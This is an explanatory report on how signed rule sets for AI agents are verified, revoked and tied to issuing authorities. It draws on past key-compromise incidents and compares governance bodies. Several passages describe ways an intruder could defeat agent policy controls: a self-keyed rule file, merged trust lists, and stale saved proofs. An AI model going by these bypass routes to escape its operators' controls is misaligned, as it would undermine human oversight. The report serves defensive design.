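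The log doesn't stop a replay by itself either. Version 7 is a genuine entry, and the verifier checks whether the bundle has been revoked, not whether a newer version exists. To save time or work offline, the verifier can rely on a proof saved in the lockfile. That proof shows that the bundle was in the log when it was installed, but it can't show that nobody has revoked it since. The design sets no maximum age for the saved proof.

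### Hardware modules and offline keys

A hardware security module is a device that stores a private key and signs files with it, but doesn't let anyone copy the key. An attacker who breaks into the server that uses the module can still have it sign his own files for as long as he controls the server.

Samuel and colleagues describe how, in August 2008, an intruder used one of the Linux company Red Hat's signing systems to sign malicious versions of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. Red Hat believed its hardware had kept the key itself safe, but the company had no secure way to revoke the key or make customers' machines distrust the packages. Samuel and colleagues therefore treat the ability to have any file signed as equivalent to stealing the key.

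Keeping a key offline protects it better, because an intruder can't get it unless a person brings it to him. TUF recommends offline keys for every role except the timestamp role and an optional one that lists download servers. The finance office could keep its root keys in safes and take them out only to replace another key. It would take out its targets keys whenever the rules change.

### Three approvals out of five

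With a threshold of 3 out of 5, a thief or a dishonest employee needs three keys, and the office can still work after losing two. If each key had a 1 percent chance of theft in a year, independently of the others, the chance of losing three would be about 1 in 100,000. The thefts are not independent if all five keys are in the same safe or on devices of the same faulty brand. Samuel and colleagues warn that keys stored together offer no more security than a single key.

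A threshold also has to allow for absences. If each person is unreachable 10 percent of the time, fewer than three of the five are available less than 1 percent of the time. If all five had to sign, the office could not issue rules 41 percent of the time.

The simplest way to enforce the threshold is to collect separate signatures. Each person signs the same manifest with their own key, and the verifier counts the valid signatures. TUF does this and counts each key only once, so one person can't sign three times. Anyone can see who approved the rules. Each signature takes up space, but three Ed25519 signatures need only 192 bytes.

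Neither agentkernel nor Microsoft's design checks how many keys have signed a bundle, so if an operator listed five keys for one publisher, any one of them would be enough to approve a bundle. This would make theft easier, because a thief could steal any of the five.

With FROST, described in RFC 9591 (2024), five people instead hold shares of one private key, and any three can jointly produce one ordinary signature. The arithmetic is easier to follow when two of three people sign, using the earlier toy numbers, where the secret was 7, the nonce 4, the challenge 5 and the signature (16, 6).

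A dealer hides the secret in the formula 7 + 3x, calculated modulo 11, and gives the three people its values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 2 and 5. Any two values determine the formula, but one value alone reveals nothing about the 7. For the first two people, the secret equals twice the first share minus the second, since 20 − 2 = 18 leaves 7. They choose nonces 1 and 3, which add up to 4, and each computes part of the response:

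```
person 1:   1 + 5 * 2 * 10     = 101    leaves 2
person 2:   3 + 5 * (-1) * 2   = -7     leaves 4
together:   2 + 4              = 6
```

The result is (16, 6), the same signature as before, although neither signer learned the secret. The real protocol takes two rounds of messages and gives each signer two nonces, so that a dishonest participant can't exploit several signing sessions at once. Unlike ordinary Ed25519, it needs fresh random numbers for every signature.

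An unmodified Ed25519 verifier can check a FROST signature, so the office could use 3-of-5 approval with agentkernel or Microsoft's design. But the signature doesn't show who signed, or whether the office required three approvals or one. To find out who approved a rule, an inspector needs separate signatures or a reliable internal record.

### Replacing a key on schedule

An issuer should replace its keys regularly, because a thief may have copied one without anybody noticing. The old and new keys have to overlap for a while, or machines that haven't received the new key will reject the new rules.

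Microsoft's sample `trust.yaml` lists two keys for Contoso, the current one and the previous one. According to a comment in the file, the previous key should be kept until the maximum bundle age has passed, which is a year by default. During that year, anyone who steals the old key can use it to sign new bundles. The end date is only in the comment, so somebody has to remember to delete the key's line. If an issuer re-signed its current bundles with the new key, operators could remove the old one much sooner.

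Once a key passes its end date, agentkernel rejects every bundle signed with it, even bundles that haven't expired. The issuer therefore has to re-sign every bundle still in use before that date.

TUF replaces keys by issuing a new root file. If the root keys change, the new file must be signed with enough of the old keys and enough of the new ones. For example, if the old file required two signatures and the new one requires three, the new file needs two signatures from old keys and three from new ones. A machine that has been switched off for two years downloads every root file it missed and checks them in order.

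### Revoking a stolen key

A stolen key must not be usable to approve its own replacement. Otherwise, the thief can sign a statement that names his own key as the new one. If the real issuer signs a competing statement with the same key, the verifier can't tell which statement is genuine.

In August 2008, an intruder broke into the signing server of Fedora, a Linux project. According to Samuel and colleagues, Fedora then sent out a new key in a package signed with the old key, which the intruder might have obtained. With the old key, the intruder could have sent out their own key in the same way.

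In TUF, a thief can't use a stolen everyday key to replace keys, because only the root role can do that. A single stolen root key can't replace the root keys either if the threshold is two or more signatures. If a thief obtains enough root keys to meet the threshold, the issuer has to deliver new ones by a separate route, and Samuel and colleagues found no reliable way to avoid this.

Microsoft's design allows three parties to revoke rules:

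- **The issuer** can post a signed revocation to the log, using any of its keys that operators still accept.
- **The holder of a recovery key** can do the same when the issuer's ordinary keys are unusable. The operator must have listed this key in advance, and the issuer should keep it offline and apart from the others.
- **The operator** can block a bundle or a key in `trust.yaml`.

Each revocation by the issuer withdraws a single bundle, identified by its hash, even if the stated reason is a stolen key. A thief can keep signing new bundles, and the issuer would have to find and revoke each one. Microsoft's revocation system can stop them all only if every operator blocks the key.

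While operators still accept the stolen key, the thief can also use it to revoke version 8, and Microsoft doesn't allow anyone to undo a revocation. The issuer then has to publish a new version signed with another key. Microsoft's recovery key can revoke bundles but can't introduce a new signing key, so every operator has to add the replacement to `trust.yaml` by hand. This is slow, but it also prevents a thief from introducing a key.

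An attacker who can freeze rule updates can also hold back revocations. Samuel and colleagues therefore recommend combining revocation with expiry dates, so that a signature stops being valid even if its revocation never arrives.

### DigiNotar in 2011

DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, signed certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the report of an investigation for DigiNotar and the Dutch interior ministry, found that an intruder entered the company's network on 17 June 2011. He reached the certificate servers on 1 July and issued his first false certificate on 10 July.

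DigiNotar kept its private keys in a hardware module, and staff activated them with smartcards. The intruder didn't have to extract any keys because he controlled all eight certificate servers and could use any key that staff had left active. The investigators identified 531 false certificates but said the list was incomplete.

One of the false certificates was for Google's websites. The attackers probably corrupted the internet's address records to send users to their own server, which presented the certificate. Browsers showed no warning because the signature was valid and they accepted DigiNotar as an authority. The investigators counted 298,140 internet addresses affected by the attack, 95 percent of them in Iran, and described this as a very rough measure of the number of users.

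DigiNotar noticed the break-in on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it knew about. It missed the Google certificate, which somebody published on 28 August. On 1 September, DigiNotar effectively revoked the remaining false certificates by changing the server that browsers use to check whether a certificate is still valid. The change didn't help people whose software never checked that server, such as users of Internet Explorer 6.

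The company couldn't list everything the intruder had signed, because he had tampered with logs stored on the same servers. He could also have made certificates that looked the same as genuine ones, including their serial numbers. Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that all certificates from the affected authorities had to be revoked, and that software makers had to remove those authorities from their trust lists. ENISA's *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by the EU's cybersecurity agency, criticized DigiNotar for not reporting the attack immediately. The Dutch government withdrew all trust in DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt that September, as iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt* reported.

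An issuer of AI rules with an intruder in its signing system would have the same problem if it kept its only list of signed bundles on the signing server, because it couldn't know which hashes to revoke. A log run by another organization would preserve the list, provided verifiers rejected any bundle that wasn't in the log.

### The Microsoft key theft disclosed in 2023

In May and June 2023, the hacking group Storm-0558 read the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organizations. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US inquiry, reports that the group had a Microsoft signing key from 2016. Microsoft used such keys to sign tokens, which a mail server accepts as proof that a user has logged in. With the key, the group could make its own tokens and didn't need anyone's password.

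The key should not have worked. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021 but delayed its removal. It was also a key for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let business mail servers accept tokens signed with it. The victims included government departments with business accounts. Together, the key and the flaw gave the group access to essentially any account on the service.

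The US State Department discovered the intrusion on 15 June through detailed access logs that it paid extra for, and contacted Microsoft the next day. Microsoft at first suspected stolen passwords or hacked devices, but on 26 June it found that the tokens had a genuine signature from the 2016 key. By then the group had downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

BTW Media reports that Microsoft ended the attack by making several changes to its own services. Because Microsoft ran the servers that checked the tokens, it didn't have to wait for customers to update a trust list, as certificate users had to after DigiNotar. An issuer whose rules run on other companies' machines doesn't have that advantage.

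Microsoft investigated 46 possible explanations for the theft. In September 2023 it published a likely cause. It later admitted this was inaccurate but didn't correct it publicly until March 2024. That month, the Board reported that Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key.

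## How does a verifier know that a key belongs to a particular authority?

A public key contains no name, so someone must first link it to an authority, such as a finance office. The verifier then attributes any signature made with the office's key to the office, even if a thief made it. To establish the link, the operator can configure the key by hand, fetch it from the office's web domain, follow a chain of certificates to it, or rely on an official register. Each method requires trusting a different party.

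### A rule file that supplies its own key

Suppose the payment rules came in one file together with the key for checking them:

```
limit:        1000
signed_by:    Finance Office
public_key:   4f1c...
signature:    a90b...
```

An intruder raises the limit to 100,000, generates a new key pair, signs the file and replaces the last two lines. A verifier that takes the key from the file now finds a valid signature from "Finance Office". The check shows only that whoever wrote the key line also signed the file. It would catch a damaged download, as a plain hash would, but not a forgery. The verifier therefore has to get its trust anchor separately from the file.

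The default rules file in MUR Commander's *mur-core 0.2.0* has a `signed_by` field, which a signing command fills in. If that field holds the public key and the calling program passes it to mur_core's signature check, the check is circular, because the file supplies the key used to verify it. If the field holds only a name, the program has to find the key elsewhere. The default file also forbids the agent from changing its rules without re-signing them, which helps only if the agent can't run the signing command.

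*Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)* (Kroehl, 2026), an Internet-Draft that is one company's proposal and not a standard, describes a signed permission that an agent shows to the services it uses. If a person later approves an action that the verifier had refused or put on hold, the verifier must take that person's public key from the original permission and never from the approval, which would be circular. Kroehl writes, "A proof that carries its own key establishes nothing." The verifier still needs a key from outside the original permission to check that permission.

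### Keys that the operator pins

The most direct method is pinning, in which the operator configures the verifier to accept a specific key. An engineer might phone the finance office on a known number, have someone read out the key's fingerprint, and add it to `trust.yaml`. If the engineer instead copies the fingerprint from the website that offers the bundle, an intruder who controls the site can replace both the fingerprint and the bundle.

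Microsoft pins a fingerprint computed from the key itself and uses the key's label only as an identifier, since an attacker can give his own key any label. If Microsoft's own project began to publish rules, it would not automatically be on the list.

Pinning involves no outside company and works without a network. But if an issuer with 500 customers changes its key, 500 operators have to edit their lists.

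### Keys published on a web domain

An issuer can also publish its key on its own website. A decentralised identifier (DID) is a name that software can turn into a document containing public keys. With the method called did:web, the document is at a web address derived from the name:

```
did:web:policies.contoso.com
https://policies.contoso.com/.well-known/did.json

did:web:contoso.com:staff:alice
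https://contoso.com/staff/alice/did.json
```

According to the W3C Credentials Community Group's *Web DID Method Specification*, the verifier fetches this file over an encrypted connection and checks that the identifier inside matches the one it looked up. The file can also assign keys to specific purposes. Kroehl requires that the issuer's document list its key for making signed statements, so a key listed only for logging in is rejected. The mail servers in the 2023 Microsoft theft lacked a comparable check and accepted a consumer key for business accounts.

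The operator now relies on everyone who can influence what appears at that address, including the company that registered the domain, whoever runs the servers that translate domain names into network addresses, the web host, and any employee who can edit the file. The encrypted connection also depends on the certificate authorities that web software accepts. The specification leaves protection of the file to whoever runs the site. Trust Over IP's *Announcing Public Review of the did:webs Method Specification* (2023) warns that anyone who can replace the file can take over the identity completely. Trust Over IP was promoting a rival method, but the specification itself also acknowledges attacks that send the verifier to a false document.

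Control of `contoso-policies.com` doesn't show that the owner is Contoso. A signature under a longer identifier such as `did:web:contoso.com:staff:alice` proves only that Alice's key made it, and the W3C Credentials Community Group warns against reading it as a statement by whoever runs the domain. An operator who wants rules from a regulator should therefore check that the identifier is for the regulator as a whole, not for a page that one employee or customer controls.

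Microsoft would combine did:web with pinning. The fingerprint in `trust.yaml` is only a hash, so the verifier gets the full key from the publisher's domain and then checks that its fingerprint is on the list. Someone who takes over the domain can't get a new key accepted, but can stop bundles from loading by removing the document that contains the key. Microsoft's *ADR 0007* (2026), the proposed record meant to govern these downloads, keeps fetched keys for five minutes by default. That seems too short for machines without an internet connection, which Microsoft also wants to support. Such machines could use did:key, which puts the public key in the identifier so that there is nothing to fetch, but changing the key then changes the identifier.

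ADR 0007 deals mainly with recognising other companies' agents, and it offers three policies for unfamiliar domains. The default accepts only domains that the operator has listed. A looser policy accepts whatever key a domain presents at first contact and compares later keys with it. The operator then doesn't have to confirm the key separately, for example by phone, but an attacker who intercepts the first contact can get their own key accepted and stored. Microsoft suggests this policy only for development and low-stakes use. The loosest policy accepts any domain with a valid key. If it were applied to rule sets, anyone who can register a domain could set rules for the agent.

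Fetching keys also creates a risk for the verifier. If the verifier contacts any address a bundle contains, a stranger can make it send requests to servers inside the company's network. Kroehl therefore tells verifiers to refuse identifiers that require a download until they can send such requests through a proxy that restricts their destinations. Microsoft reduces the risk by looking up the publisher in `trust.yaml` before contacting the publisher's domain.

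Newer methods are designed to make did:web less dependent on the domain. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *The did:webvh DID Method* adds a verifiable history of the document and an identifier whose security doesn't rely on the domain name system.

### Certificate chains

A certificate chain lets an operator accept many issuers after configuring a single key. Suppose a parent company installs its public root key on every machine that runs an agent. It signs a certificate for its compliance department, which signs a certificate linking the finance office's name to its key. Both certificates are sent with the bundle. The verifier checks the first certificate with the root key, the second with the department's key, and the manifest with the office's key.

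The verifier must also check the dates on each certificate and whether each holder may certify others. Without the last check, the finance office could make a certificate for the legal department and sign rules in that department's name.

When the finance office changes its key, the compliance department issues a new certificate, and the agents' machines don't need to change. However, the company has to rely on every certifier in the chain. The DigiNotar break-in showed how much damage a compromised certifier can do when verifiers accept its certificates for any name. A private root reduces this risk because outsiders can't issue certificates under it.

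nono, an open-source program that restricts what AI agents can do on a computer, lets operators identify a publisher by its code repository. For example, an operator can accept instruction files signed by an automated process in one GitHub repository, and only for tagged releases. The signing key no longer needs a place on the list. The operator instead relies on GitHub, on the service that certifies the repository's identity, and on everyone who can change the process or create a release. Microsoft would accept such records as evidence of how a publisher built a bundle, but never as sufficient reason to load it.

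### The EU's trusted lists and qualified seals

None of these methods has to identify a legal entity. The European Union's eIDAS regulation of 2014, revised in 2024, does so through supervised companies that vouch for keys. Each member state appoints a supervisory body. An accredited assessor first audits any company that wants to issue "qualified" certificates, and the supervisory body uses the audit report to decide whether to grant the company that status. The company then needs a new audit at least every two years.

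Each member state publishes a signed, machine-readable list of its approved companies, called qualified trust service providers. The European Commission publishes a signed list that points to the national ones. The finance office wouldn't appear on any of these lists, so a verifier would look for the provider that issued the office's certificate, then use that certificate to check the office's seal.

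In EU law, an electronic seal is the equivalent of a person's electronic signature for a company or public body. Before issuing a certificate for a qualified seal, the provider has to verify the organisation's identity. The certificate gives the organisation's name and, where it has one, its registration number, and a certified device has to create the seal. Courts presume that data with a qualified seal are unaltered and come from that organisation, so anyone who disputes this has to produce evidence. A court can't reject other electronic seals merely because they are electronic or not qualified, but this presumption doesn't apply to them. The regulation's preamble mentions that organisations can seal software code, so they should be able to seal a rule set too.

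The presumption covers only integrity and origin. It doesn't establish which employee approved the payment limit, or whether the organisation had any right to set rules for the agent. The trusted lists also have no category for bodies that govern AI. Supervision doesn't guarantee security either. DigiNotar was registered with a Dutch regulator as an issuer of qualified certificates when it was hacked in 2011, before eIDAS.

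Microsoft's verifier accepts only Ed25519 signatures, so it couldn't check a seal made with RSA or ECDSA. An issuer could add such a seal as a second signature for auditors and courts, while agents continued to check the Ed25519 signature.

### Mandato's signed permissions

Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, applies these legal instruments to AI agents. His proposed system places a proxy between an agent and its tools. The proxy compares each action with a mandate, a signed document that specifies who authorised the agent, which tools it may use, on what conditions and until when. A mandate for the payments agent might look like this in simplified form:

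```
principal:    Example Ltd, identified by its organisational seal
agent:        the payments agent's key and software version
grant 1:      initiate_payment, amount 0 to 1000        auto
grant 2:      initiate_payment, amount 1001 to 50000    confirm
valid:        1 to 31 October 2026
```

The proxy allows a payment of 800 dollars, holds one of 1,500 until a person confirms it, and refuses one of 60,000 because no grant covers it. No AI model takes part in this decision. The tool servers accept connections only from the proxy, so the agent can't bypass it. The proxy also logs every decision. Each log entry contains a hash of the previous one, so a later edit would cause a hash mismatch.

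Racioppi plans to introduce qualified services in three steps. First, organisations would sign their mandates with qualified certificates or seals. Second, a qualified provider would timestamp the log at intervals. Both steps would use existing services. Third, a new service would issue sealed extracts of the log as evidence for audits and court cases. Racioppi says this new service is the subject of partnership talks.

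A qualified signature would make it hard for a company to deny later that it had authorised the agent. Racioppi also models the document on the Italian civil-law contract of mandate, in which one party acts on another's behalf, so that signing it would itself be a legal act. He concedes that this reading is not settled law. The comparison of the system with EU legislation is also his own, and he labels it indicative.

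The paper dates from August 2026 and describes a system under construction. Its specification has more than 170 requirements, but the evaluation is still a plan, and the paper reports no results. Racioppi wants the proxy to add no more than 5 percent to the median time a tool takes, in at least 95 percent of automatically approved calls. He also plans to interrupt the proxy and check that every call still appears in the log, and to time an independent check of a million log entries.

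### Limits on what an issuer may regulate

A verifier needs to know both who signed a bundle and what that publisher may change. Microsoft would set those limits in `trust.yaml` by listing the subjects each publisher may change. The six possible subjects are prohibitions, permissions, outgoing network connections, cost controls, content filters and human approval.

Microsoft's sample file includes an outside publisher that may supply permissions and content filters but nothing else. Suppose this publisher releases a filter that stops the agent from sending card numbers in messages. The bundle also contains a `limits:` entry that raises the agent's spending limit to 100,000 dollars. The publisher's key is on the list, the signature is valid and every file hash matches. The verifier then compares three sets of subjects:

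```
declared in the manifest:    content filters
found in the rules:          content filters, cost controls
permitted in trust.yaml:     permissions, content filters
result:                      refused in step 10
```

The verifier parses the rules instead of relying on the manifest, which would have allowed the bundle to load. It finds the `limits:` entry, classifies it as a cost control and rejects the whole bundle, including the harmless filter. Moving the limit to a section with an invented name wouldn't help, because the verifier also rejects sections it can't classify unless the operator has allowed them for that publisher. This only works if programmers update the classification whenever they add a new kind of rule.

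The categories are coarse, though. Suppose the publisher wrote an ordinary permission instead, such as "allow payments up to 100,000 dollars." On a literal reading, the design would classify this only as a permission, which the sample publisher may supply. The bundle would load, and only a prohibition or approval rule from another bundle could stop the payment. An operator who wants only content filters should switch off permissions for that publisher.

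The subject list also doesn't distinguish tighter rules from looser ones, so a publisher allowed to edit cost controls can lower a limit from 5,000 to 1,000 or raise it to 100,000. Microsoft's record specifies how prohibitions from several bundles combine, but not which of two conflicting spending limits applies.

Kroehl and Racioppi handle amounts better, in the related case where one agent passes its permission on to another. The second permission may only narrow the first. If the first allows payments of up to 500 dollars, Kroehl's verifier accepts a second permission for 300 dollars and rejects one for 800. It also rejects a limit in euros unless the operator has configured a conversion, because it can't otherwise compare the two amounts. A parent company could limit its subsidiaries' rules in the same way.

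An issuer's authority can also be limited by service and region. *Trust Bundles*, part of the MPCP payment protocol, describes lists of issuers approved for a particular service in a particular region. A verifier at a German electric-car charging station, for example, loads the list for charging in Germany and ignores issuers approved only for parking or tolls.

### Who protects the list of trusted issuers?

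The verifier needs a first piece of data that no earlier signature protects, which is known as the bootstrap problem. In every method, the operator configures this data, such as a fingerprint, a domain name or a root key.

In Microsoft's design that data is in `trust.yaml`, which the platform protects for now. Besides using file permissions or a read-only server image, a company can keep the file in a repository where a second person has to approve every change. Microsoft's planned editing tool could propose a change to the file but not push it to running agents. These measures are cheap and familiar, but they don't stop a dishonest administrator who controls the platform from changing the file. The loader records the file's hash at startup, which reveals such a change only if somebody compares the hash with a value stored elsewhere.

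Under Microsoft's plan for a signed list, the verifier would hold one bootstrap key and use it to check `trust.yaml` at every startup. A company could change the list weekly while keeping the bootstrap key for years, so it could store that key somewhere difficult to alter. Like a rule set, the signed list would need a version number to prevent rollbacks. Signing the list achieves little if an intruder can replace the verifier or the bootstrap key.

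Hardware can protect both the verifier and its list. Some processors have fuses that the manufacturer sets once to store the hash of a public key permanently. When the machine starts, built-in code checks the first program with that key. Each program then checks the next, and the chain can extend to the verifier and its list. Neither an intruder who controls the operating system nor the owner can reset the fuses, so if the owner loses the private key and the processor has no spare slot for another, the device may need replacing. A company that rents cloud servers also has to rely on the cloud provider for this protection.

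Platform protection with a second reviewer is a reasonable start for a company that runs its own servers. A signed list is worthwhile when many teams or sites share it. A fixed key suits devices that strangers can reach, such as charging stations.

Programs that combine several lists need extra care. nono merges lists from the software, the user and the project folder the agent is working in. According to its documentation, a project can't weaken the user's settings. A project can't remove a blocked file or replace the key of a publisher the user has already named. But the merging function keeps every publisher from every list, so a project could add its own author as a publisher under a new name. Unless other code checks the project's list first, a stranger's folder could supply both the signed instructions and the publisher entry that makes nono accept them, which is the circular case again.

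### The methods compared

The entries on legal standing apply to the EU. "Ordinary evidence" means a court may consider the signature, but the party relying on it has to prove who made it.

| Method | Whom the operator trusts | Replacing an issuer's key | Offline use | Legal standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key inside the rule file | Whoever last wrote the file | Anyone can do it | Yes | Ordinary evidence, but very weak |
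| Pinned key | Its own staff and the route by which the fingerprint arrived | Every operator edits a list | Yes | Ordinary evidence |
| did:web alone | The domain's owner, registrar and host, and web certificate authorities | The issuer edits one file | Only with a saved copy | Ordinary evidence |
| did:web with a pinned key | As for a pinned key, while the domain can still block loading | The issuer edits its file and every operator edits a list | Only with a saved copy | Ordinary evidence |
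| Private certificate chain | The root's owner and every certifier below it | A certifier issues a new certificate | Yes, but without news of revocations | Ordinary evidence |
| Qualified seal and trusted list | The provider, its auditor and the national supervisor | The provider issues a new certificate | With saved lists, but without news of revocations | Presumption of integrity and origin |
| Bootstrap key fixed in hardware | The device's maker and the holder of the private key | Issuers' keys change through a signed list, but the fixed key may require a new device | Yes | None of its own |

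## Who should count as a recognised governance authority?

Confirming by phone call or certificate that a key belongs to the finance office doesn't establish that the finance office should write the payments agent's rules. A body becomes a recognised authority when an operator configures the verifier to accept its signed rules, or when a law requires the operator to accept them. Developers, operators, regulators, auditors and designers of technical protocols could all fill this role. None has a good claim to write every rule, so somebody has to decide which body may write which rules and what happens when two bodies disagree.

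### Three meanings of authority

A body is technically recognised if its key is on the verifier's list. It is legally competent if a law gives it power to set the rule. It is legitimate if the people the rule affects have good reason to accept its decision, for example because they had a say in it or can appeal against it.

An intruder who adds his key to `trust.yaml` is recognised only in the technical sense. A statute may let a ministry under a military government regulate AI systems, but the people it governs had no say in giving it that power, and a foreign company's verifier doesn't list the ministry's key.

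*Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026), an essay for the California Law Review, describes a group that could claim only legitimacy. In 2023 the AI developer Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, gender, income and geography, to contribute principles for an AI system. The participants held no signing key and had no legal power over anyone's software.

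A signature check tests only whether rules were signed with a key on the system's list of recognised authorities. If a military government's key were on that list, the system would load its rules just as it would load an elected government's.

### Developers

The companies that train AI models already write rules for them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models, and Anthropic calls it "the final authority on our vision for Claude". Askell and Carlsmith report in the document that Askell wrote most of it, with contributions from colleagues, outsiders and several Claude models. Anthropic lets anyone reuse the text without permission, so anyone could edit a copy and sign it, and only the signing key would distinguish Anthropic's version.

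The constitution ranks Anthropic's instructions above those of the businesses that deploy Claude, and those businesses' instructions above users'. OpenAI has a similar ranking, and its *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that each policy and instruction has an authority level. Users and developers who build on the model can't override the hard rules, such as the one against helping to make a bomb. They can override many defaults, so a user who asks for insulting jokes about himself should normally get them.

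OpenAI justifies this arrangement by arguing that a small set of fixed rules leaves people as much freedom as safety allows. Its *Model Spec* (2025) adds that a model needs to know whose instructions count, or it may follow malicious ones hidden in a website. OpenAI also accepts that rules for the model's behaviour can't deal with every risk.

Developers have a practical claim to be recognised as governance authorities. They know how their models fail, and they can correct a fault for every customer at once. Somebody has to choose the values a model learns, and a developer that publishes its choices at least lets others criticise them.

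Abiri replies that openness about a decision doesn't give a company the right to make it. Claude operates in dozens of countries, but a team in San Francisco chose its values. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, similarly argues that the word "constitution" gives a corporate product the symbolic authority of public law.

Abiri's main evidence is the 2023 experiment. The public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's by roughly 50 percent and put more weight on impartiality and accessibility. Researchers trained one model on each set, and the one trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on language and reasoning tests. Abiri complains that Anthropic then published its 2026 constitution without mentioning these results.

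The experiment shows that public participation is feasible and changes the outcome. It doesn't show that the public would reject the other half of Anthropic's principles, since participants may not have thought of them. The comparison also used Anthropic's much shorter 2023 text, and 1,000 Americans don't represent users elsewhere.

Developers have a good claim to set limits that almost everyone accepts, such as a ban on helping people build bombs, but a weaker claim to settle questions that divide the public.

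### Operators

The organisation that runs an agent decides which keys its verifier accepts and has the legal power to make many of the agent's rules. A company may cap its own payments without outside approval, for example. Its finance director also knows better than a developer or a regulator what a suspicious invoice looks like.

This claim is weaker when the rules affect outsiders. Loan applicants never agreed to the rules of the bank's AI system, and the bank may profit from rules that harm them. If the bank is also the only recognised authority, it can sign looser rules whenever the current ones become inconvenient.

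A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense shows how much depends on the operator. As Abiri recounts, the department demanded access to Claude for "all lawful purposes" in February 2026. Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were in a contract. Claude's constitution played no part, because Anthropic had written it for its general-access models. The department then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

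If Anthropic had instead written its two limits as signed rules for a policy engine on the military's servers, the administrator of those servers could have deleted Anthropic's key from the list and loaded other rules. A signature would have made the change easier to detect, but Anthropic would still have needed a court or a contract to reverse it.

### Regulators

A regulator has powers that a company can't give itself, and people can usually challenge the regulator's decisions in court. The EU's AI Act of 2024, for example, lets national authorities order a company to correct an AI system or withdraw it from the market. The European Commission can demand documents about general-purpose models and evaluate the models. These powers work through the company, which has to change its system when ordered to. The Act doesn't require anyone to load a rule file that a regulator has signed.

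A regulator that wanted to issue such files would have to turn legal language into exact conditions. The AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems but doesn't say how large a payment must be before a person has to approve it. An official who signs a rule with a limit of 1,000 euros adds to the law, so the regulator needs the power to do that and the company needs a way to challenge the limit.

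Sanctions lists are easier, since the law already names the people and companies that nobody may pay. A regulator could sign the list and let the company set the payment limits. This would also save thousands of operators from copying the names by hand and making errors.

### Auditors and standards bodies

An auditor is better suited to checking rules than to writing them. A firm that does both checks its own work, and its client usually pays for the audit. *The Covenant* (Howlett, 2026), a proposed protocol for controlling AI agents and their payments, separates these jobs. An accredited auditor inspects an organisation's key storage, logs and emergency stop tests, and the authority above that organisation then signs the certificate. Oversight bodies get a key that lets them verify log entries but not sign them.

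Microsoft's proposed bundle format lets a publisher list the standards that a bundle complies with, but the verifier doesn't confirm these claims, so a claim of compliance can be mistaken for an endorsement. Anyone can write "HIPAA", the name of the main US health privacy law, in the manifest and sign it. The signature proves only that the signer made the claim. An operator who relies on such claims should ask for a separate signature from the auditor over the bundle's hash.

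Standards bodies bring together technical experts, and laws often give their standards extra force. Under the AI Act, a company that follows an officially listed European standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. But the experts often work for companies that will have to comply, so they may prefer rules that suit their employers.

### Authors of protocols

Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. A draft by an individual has no IETF endorsement and expires after six months unless the author replaces it. Howlett's protocol and Aylward's AIGA, which would have high-risk agents contact an approving authority, are both individual drafts.

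The formatting of both drafts can make them look more official than they are. The header of Aylward's AIGA draft names a "Network Working Group", but the IETF's tracker lists it as an individual document outside any IETF publication stream. Howlett chose the label "Standards Track" for his draft, and its sample rules have identifiers that start with "rfc9697", though the draft has no RFC number.

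The AIGA version with regional authorities is dated 26 January 2026 and expired on 30 July, with no known successor. An earlier version by Aylward, from November 2025, has also expired. *Artificial Intelligence Governance Architecture (AIGA)* (Aylward, 2026), dated 13 January, describes a separate protocol with the same initials. Howlett's draft expires on 10 December.

An expired draft can still contain good ideas. Neither author claims the right to govern anyone, but a protocol still distributes power. Aylward, for example, would have one body register agents, approve their actions and coordinate their exclusion from the network. A legislature would normally debate whether to combine those powers.

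### Local lists, regional authorities and national registries

Any arrangement for recognising authorities has to withstand three kinds of pressure. Supervised companies may gain influence over their supervisor, which political scientists call capture. A government or court may force a key holder to sign a rule, which I'll call compelled signing. And two countries may impose conflicting rules.

Microsoft avoids a central authority. There is no global registry of approved publishers, and each operator's own list starts empty. Anyone who wanted to influence all agents would have to persuade or corrupt thousands of operators. If a government forced one publisher to sign looser rules, operators abroad could decline to install them.

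But the empty list also lets a company choose lenient publishers, so it protects the public only if a law or a customer requires something stricter. Microsoft expects new users to find the empty list difficult and would help them with a clear error message and a one-line command for adding a publisher. Many will probably copy that command from a tutorial, which would give the tutorial's author considerable influence over which publishers they trust.

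Microsoft would also keep the existing command that loads a HIPAA template without a signed bundle. For operators who never set up a trust list, Microsoft's engineers would in effect be the authority on HIPAA, a US health law. The record leaves open whether the project should publish an official set of signed rules and which compliance frameworks it should endorse. Microsoft calls these "governance questions, not architecture questions" and wants to decide them with the community.

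Aylward would put regional authorities, such as one for North America and one for Europe, under a single root key kept offline. High-risk actions would need approval from at least two regions, and the regions would check each other's logs every hour. The draft covers authorities compromised by hackers or a court order. Under the two-region rule, a region compelled by a court couldn't approve a high-risk action alone.

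The root is the weak point, and Aylward doesn't specify who would hold it or who would appoint the regional authorities. Unless the rules prevented it, a government that controlled the root could certify a new region and use it to supply the second approval. The authorities would also be an obvious target for capture, because they would decide which agents may operate. Cloud companies would refuse service to agents on the authorities' quarantine list, and internet providers would block those agents. Operators could appeal to an independent review board, but the draft doesn't specify who would choose its members.

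China is building a national system for identifying agents, but it does not cover the signing of their rules. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) describes seven standards that a state institute developed with more than 70 companies. A registration provider verifies each agent, gives it a unique code and issues its credentials. The provider can later suspend or revoke the agent's identity. Agents must authenticate each other before they interact.

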